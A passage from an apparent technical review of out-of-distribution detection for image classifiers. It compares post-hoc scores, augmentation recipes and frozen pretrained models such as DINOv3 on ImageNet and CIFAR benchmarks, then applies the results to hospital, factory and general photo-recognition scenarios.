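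Some of these delays probably come from the implementation. ASH only sorts and rescales a couple of thousand numbers per image. Nearest neighbours compares each image with 1.2 million stored vectors of 2,048 numbers, which takes about 2.5 billion multiplications, fewer than the ResNet-50 itself performs. In the first version's CIFAR-100 timings, where the store is much smaller, nearest neighbours took 85 seconds and MSP took 77.

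The 1.2 million training feature vectors that nearest neighbours stores take up about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number, roughly 100 times as much as the network's weights. Mahalanobis distance needs the training features only during fitting. Afterwards it stores 1,000 class averages and one covariance matrix, which take up about 25 megabytes, although Zhang and colleagues list it alongside nearest neighbours as needing a lot of storage. MSP needs no extra storage.

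Stored features also raise a privacy concern, because an attacker who obtains them might recover information about the training images. Zhang and colleagues warn of this for nearest-neighbour methods and for SHE, which compares an input's features with a stored pattern for each class. They cite work on privacy leaks in federated learning, where several parties train a model together. That work did not test an OOD detector, so it does not measure the risk here. The risk is still plausible, and it is greater for individual feature vectors than for averages over many images.

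### Better training for a post-hoc score

Some combinations of retraining and post-hoc scoring work well. The next table shows by how many points six augmentation recipes changed the results on ImageNet-1K, relative to ordinary training.

| Recipe | ID accuracy | MSP, near-OOD | ASH, near-OOD | ASH, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | +1.45 | +1.47 | +3.99 | +0.31 |
| RandAugment | +0.72 | +0.58 | +1.64 | −0.73 |
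| DeepAugment | +0.59 | +0.65 | +0.97 | −1.84 |
| PixMix | +1.26 | +0.84 | +0.75 | −3.57 |
| RegMixup | +0.50 | +1.02 | +0.28 | −0.39 |
| StyleAugment | −1.50 | −0.24 | +0.04 | −0.84 |

AugMix is clearly the best retraining recipe, and it also raises accuracy. On near-OOD data, switching from MSP to ASH on the ordinary network gains 2.15 points, and using AugMix with MSP gains 1.47. Combining AugMix with ASH gains 6.14 points, well above the two separate gains' sum of 3.62. The other recipes do much worse, and all five lower ASH's far-OOD AUROC. Each figure comes from a single network, so the small differences may be noise.

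AugMix helps more when the ID test data include corrupted and restyled images. In that test, it raised SHE's near-OOD AUROC from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best result, and MSP's from 60.8% to 63.1%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that augmentation makes a network rely less on spurious features, which correlate with a class in the training images but don't define it. If a network recognises sheep partly by the texture of grass, an unknown animal on grass will also activate its "sheep" features. Distorting the texture during training makes it a less reliable clue, so the network has to rely more on the animal. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation, though it fits the larger gains on near-OOD data.

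Augmentation can still hurt a detector if the training recipe removes the pattern the detector uses. RegMixup, which trains on blended images as well as clean ones, hurt ASH on ImageNet-200 but raised MSP's near-OOD AUROC by 0.8 points. Choosing the recipe and the score together is safer, as Krumpl and colleagues' results also suggest.

### Leaving a pretrained model frozen

Another possibility is to use a model that someone else has trained on a huge collection of images, without changing its weights. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested this on 59 pairings of a model and a task. The vision models included three generations of DINO, a family of transformers that learn from images without labels. The language models were BERT and three sizes of Qwen3.

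Their simplest detector needs no class labels. It fits one Gaussian to the features of all the known images and scores a new image by its distance from that Gaussian, which is the $D_0$ that the relative Mahalanobis score subtracts. This distance may be useful by itself here because a pretrained model has features for many things outside the known classes. If the known classes are vehicles, for example, a feature that distinguishes one fish from another hardly varies among the known images, so a fish ends up many standard deviations away from them.

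The average AUROC on six small-scale tests was 99.1% with DINOv3's large model. Most of those tests are easy, such as telling faces from house numbers. The table shows the hardest of them, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, beside OpenOOD's near-OOD sets for ImageNet-200.

| Frozen DINOv3 model | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 against SSB-hard | ImageNet-200 against NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 86.4% | 71.4% | 70.0% |
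| Base | 92.3% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Large | 97.0% | 86.5% | 90.8% |

The benefit depends on having a large enough pretrained model. On ImageNet-200, the large model averages 88.7%, higher than every result in OpenOOD's comparison, including OE at 84.8%. The small and base models average 70.7% and 79.7%, which is worse than MSP on an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 (83.3%).

Barkley and colleagues also tested ReSCOPED, which trains a small diffusion model on the frozen features and measures how typical an input is of its surroundings. On ImageNet-200, it trailed the Gaussian by 9.3 points with features from the small model, led by 3.7 with the base model and trailed by 0.5 with the large one. They conclude that the choice of detector matters less as models grow, which holds for these two detectors but probably not in general. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution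 Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average FPR95 of 28.3% for nearest neighbours and 52.3% for the energy score, using DINOv2 on ImageNet-1K.

The same experiments show that retraining can still help a strong pretrained model. Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K made detection worse on three of four OOD sets. Zhao and colleagues then replaced the model's last block with several copies, each for a group of related classes, and added a form of Mixup that blends images less strongly for classes the model already classifies well. FPR95 fell from 28.3% to 17.0%, and ID accuracy rose slightly, from 86.0% to 86.4%. The training details mattered, since this Mixup alone made detection slightly worse without a penalty on the length of the feature vectors.

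### Who pays for the pretraining?

Large-scale pretraining mostly shifts the computation to whoever trains the model. *DINOv2* (2023) reports that one pretraining run of its largest model takes 22,000 GPU-hours, compared with 1,000 for fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K. The whole project used about 200,000 GPU-days, equivalent to more than 200 such runs. This makes sense if thousands of people reuse the model, because the computation per user is then small. But fields without a suitable public model may have to do the pretraining themselves.

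A large vision transformer does roughly 30 times as much arithmetic per image as a ResNet-18, for as long as the system runs. For a battery-powered camera, retraining a small network for a few hours could easily use less energy overall than running the transformer.

As with EVA02-L, SSB-hard's "unknown" classes may also have been in the pretraining data, because they come from ImageNet-21K. *Evaluating General Purpose Vision Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) reports that roughly 100 million of DINOv2's 142 million training images came from a search for web images similar to ImageNet-21K. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) lists ImageNet-22k, another name for the same collection, among the images used to start the search. DINOv2 was therefore very likely trained on many of SSB-hard's classes. The checkpoints in the frozen-model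 study were trained on a newer collection, LVD-1689M, described in *DINOv3* (2025). Barkley and colleagues don't report checking LVD-1689M for the test classes.

Such overlap can matter. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* compared 54 classifiers on unknown classes from ImageNet-21K. Models pretrained on ImageNet-21K had much higher AUROC than the others, although ID accuracy differed little.

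Overlap between the pretraining images and the test outliers can't fully explain DINOv3's results, because all three model sizes were trained on the same image collection and their results differ by 18 points. Overlap also doesn't necessarily make the test unfair. If the unknown inputs met in use are everyday objects, the pretraining images will include those too. The results are much weaker evidence of how well a model would detect a rare disease or a new kind of machine fault. DINOv2's training images, for instance, probably included few or no medical scans.

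Some unknown classes are hard to detect even with very large models. With the largest DINOv2, a linear classifier trained on both known and unknown examples still fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, a set of unknown classes from ImageNet-21K. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* calls this error irreducible, but the limit applies only to linear scores, and a more flexible score might do better.

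### A model whose weights cannot be changed

Suppose a hospital uses a certified classifier of skin lesions. If the software reports only probabilities, maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the obvious choice. If it also reports logits, the hospital can try the maximum logit and energy scores. If the hospital has penultimate-layer features and some in-distribution images, it can add relative Mahalanobis distance, which doesn't require keeping a feature vector for every patient.

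The hospital should compare these scores on its own images, including some lesion types the classifier doesn't cover. Krumpl and colleagues' results strongly support testing the particular pairing of network and detector, although their networks all classified everyday photographs. There is much less reason to expect good detection of an unfamiliar disease. MARVEL reached an AUROC of only 54% on skin lesions left out of training, even though it retrained its network.

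A frozen pretrained model could also run beside the certified classifier, even if the software reports only a label, because the label-free detector needs only the images. The evidence for this approach comes from everyday photographs, so it justifies only a trial on skin lesions.

### A ten-class inspection system with known faults

Suppose a factory camera sorts ten kinds of metal part, and engineers already know the usual faults, such as scratches, dents and missing holes. A score designed to find new classes may well accept a scratched bolt, because it is still a bolt. But the factory can photograph these faults and use the images for outlier exposure, which works best when the training outliers resemble the ones met later. Retraining a ten-class network also takes little compute.

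I would be cautious about how far the benchmarks support this.

OE had the best near-OOD result on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 94.8%, but its test outliers were new kinds of object rather than damaged examples of known ones. The closest test of fault detection is MVTec-AD, a set of industrial images that Yang and colleagues included in the first OpenOOD. It has no class labels to train a classifier on, so none of the three families has a result there. PatchCore, an anomaly detector that compares patches of an image with stored patches from fault-free examples, reached an AUROC of 98.0% without using any faulty images. The factory should try a detector of that kind before assuming it needs outlier exposure.

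If the factory does retrain, it should leave one kind of fault out of training and test on that. If the network then does well on scratches but poorly on missing holes, which were left out, it has learned little beyond the listed faults, and the factory could keep the anomaly detector running as well. The factory should also repeat the accuracy test under different lighting, because OE affected accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images. For a fault with plenty of examples, adding an ordinary labelled class may be simpler.

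### A thousand-class recogniser

For a general photo recogniser with 1,000 classes, the first thing to try is a post-hoc score on a well-trained network. The leading candidate is ASH on a network trained with AugMix, which does not reduce accuracy. There is good evidence for this choice on a ResNet-50, but not on a transformer, where ASH did much worse.

If the budget allows a large pretrained model, frozen features with a nearest-neighbour or Mahalanobis score are the better starting point. Zhang and colleagues found that DINOv2 with only a new linear classifier beat an ordinary network of the same architecture in every ImageNet-1K detection test and was also more accurate. The label-free Gaussian is less certain to work well at this scale, because its hardest published test has 200 known classes.

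Specialised retraining is the last option to try. The drop in FPR95 from 28.3% to 17.0% is large enough to justify an attempt, but it comes from the paper that proposed the method and was measured on four test sets that contain mostly plants, scenes and textures. Look-alikes of the known classes are a much harder test, and the best detector on a strong network still accepted 65% of them in Fi-ImageNet-1k. Outlier exposure is hard to recommend here unless there are outliers that contain none of the 1,000 classes and still resemble the unknown objects users will photograph.
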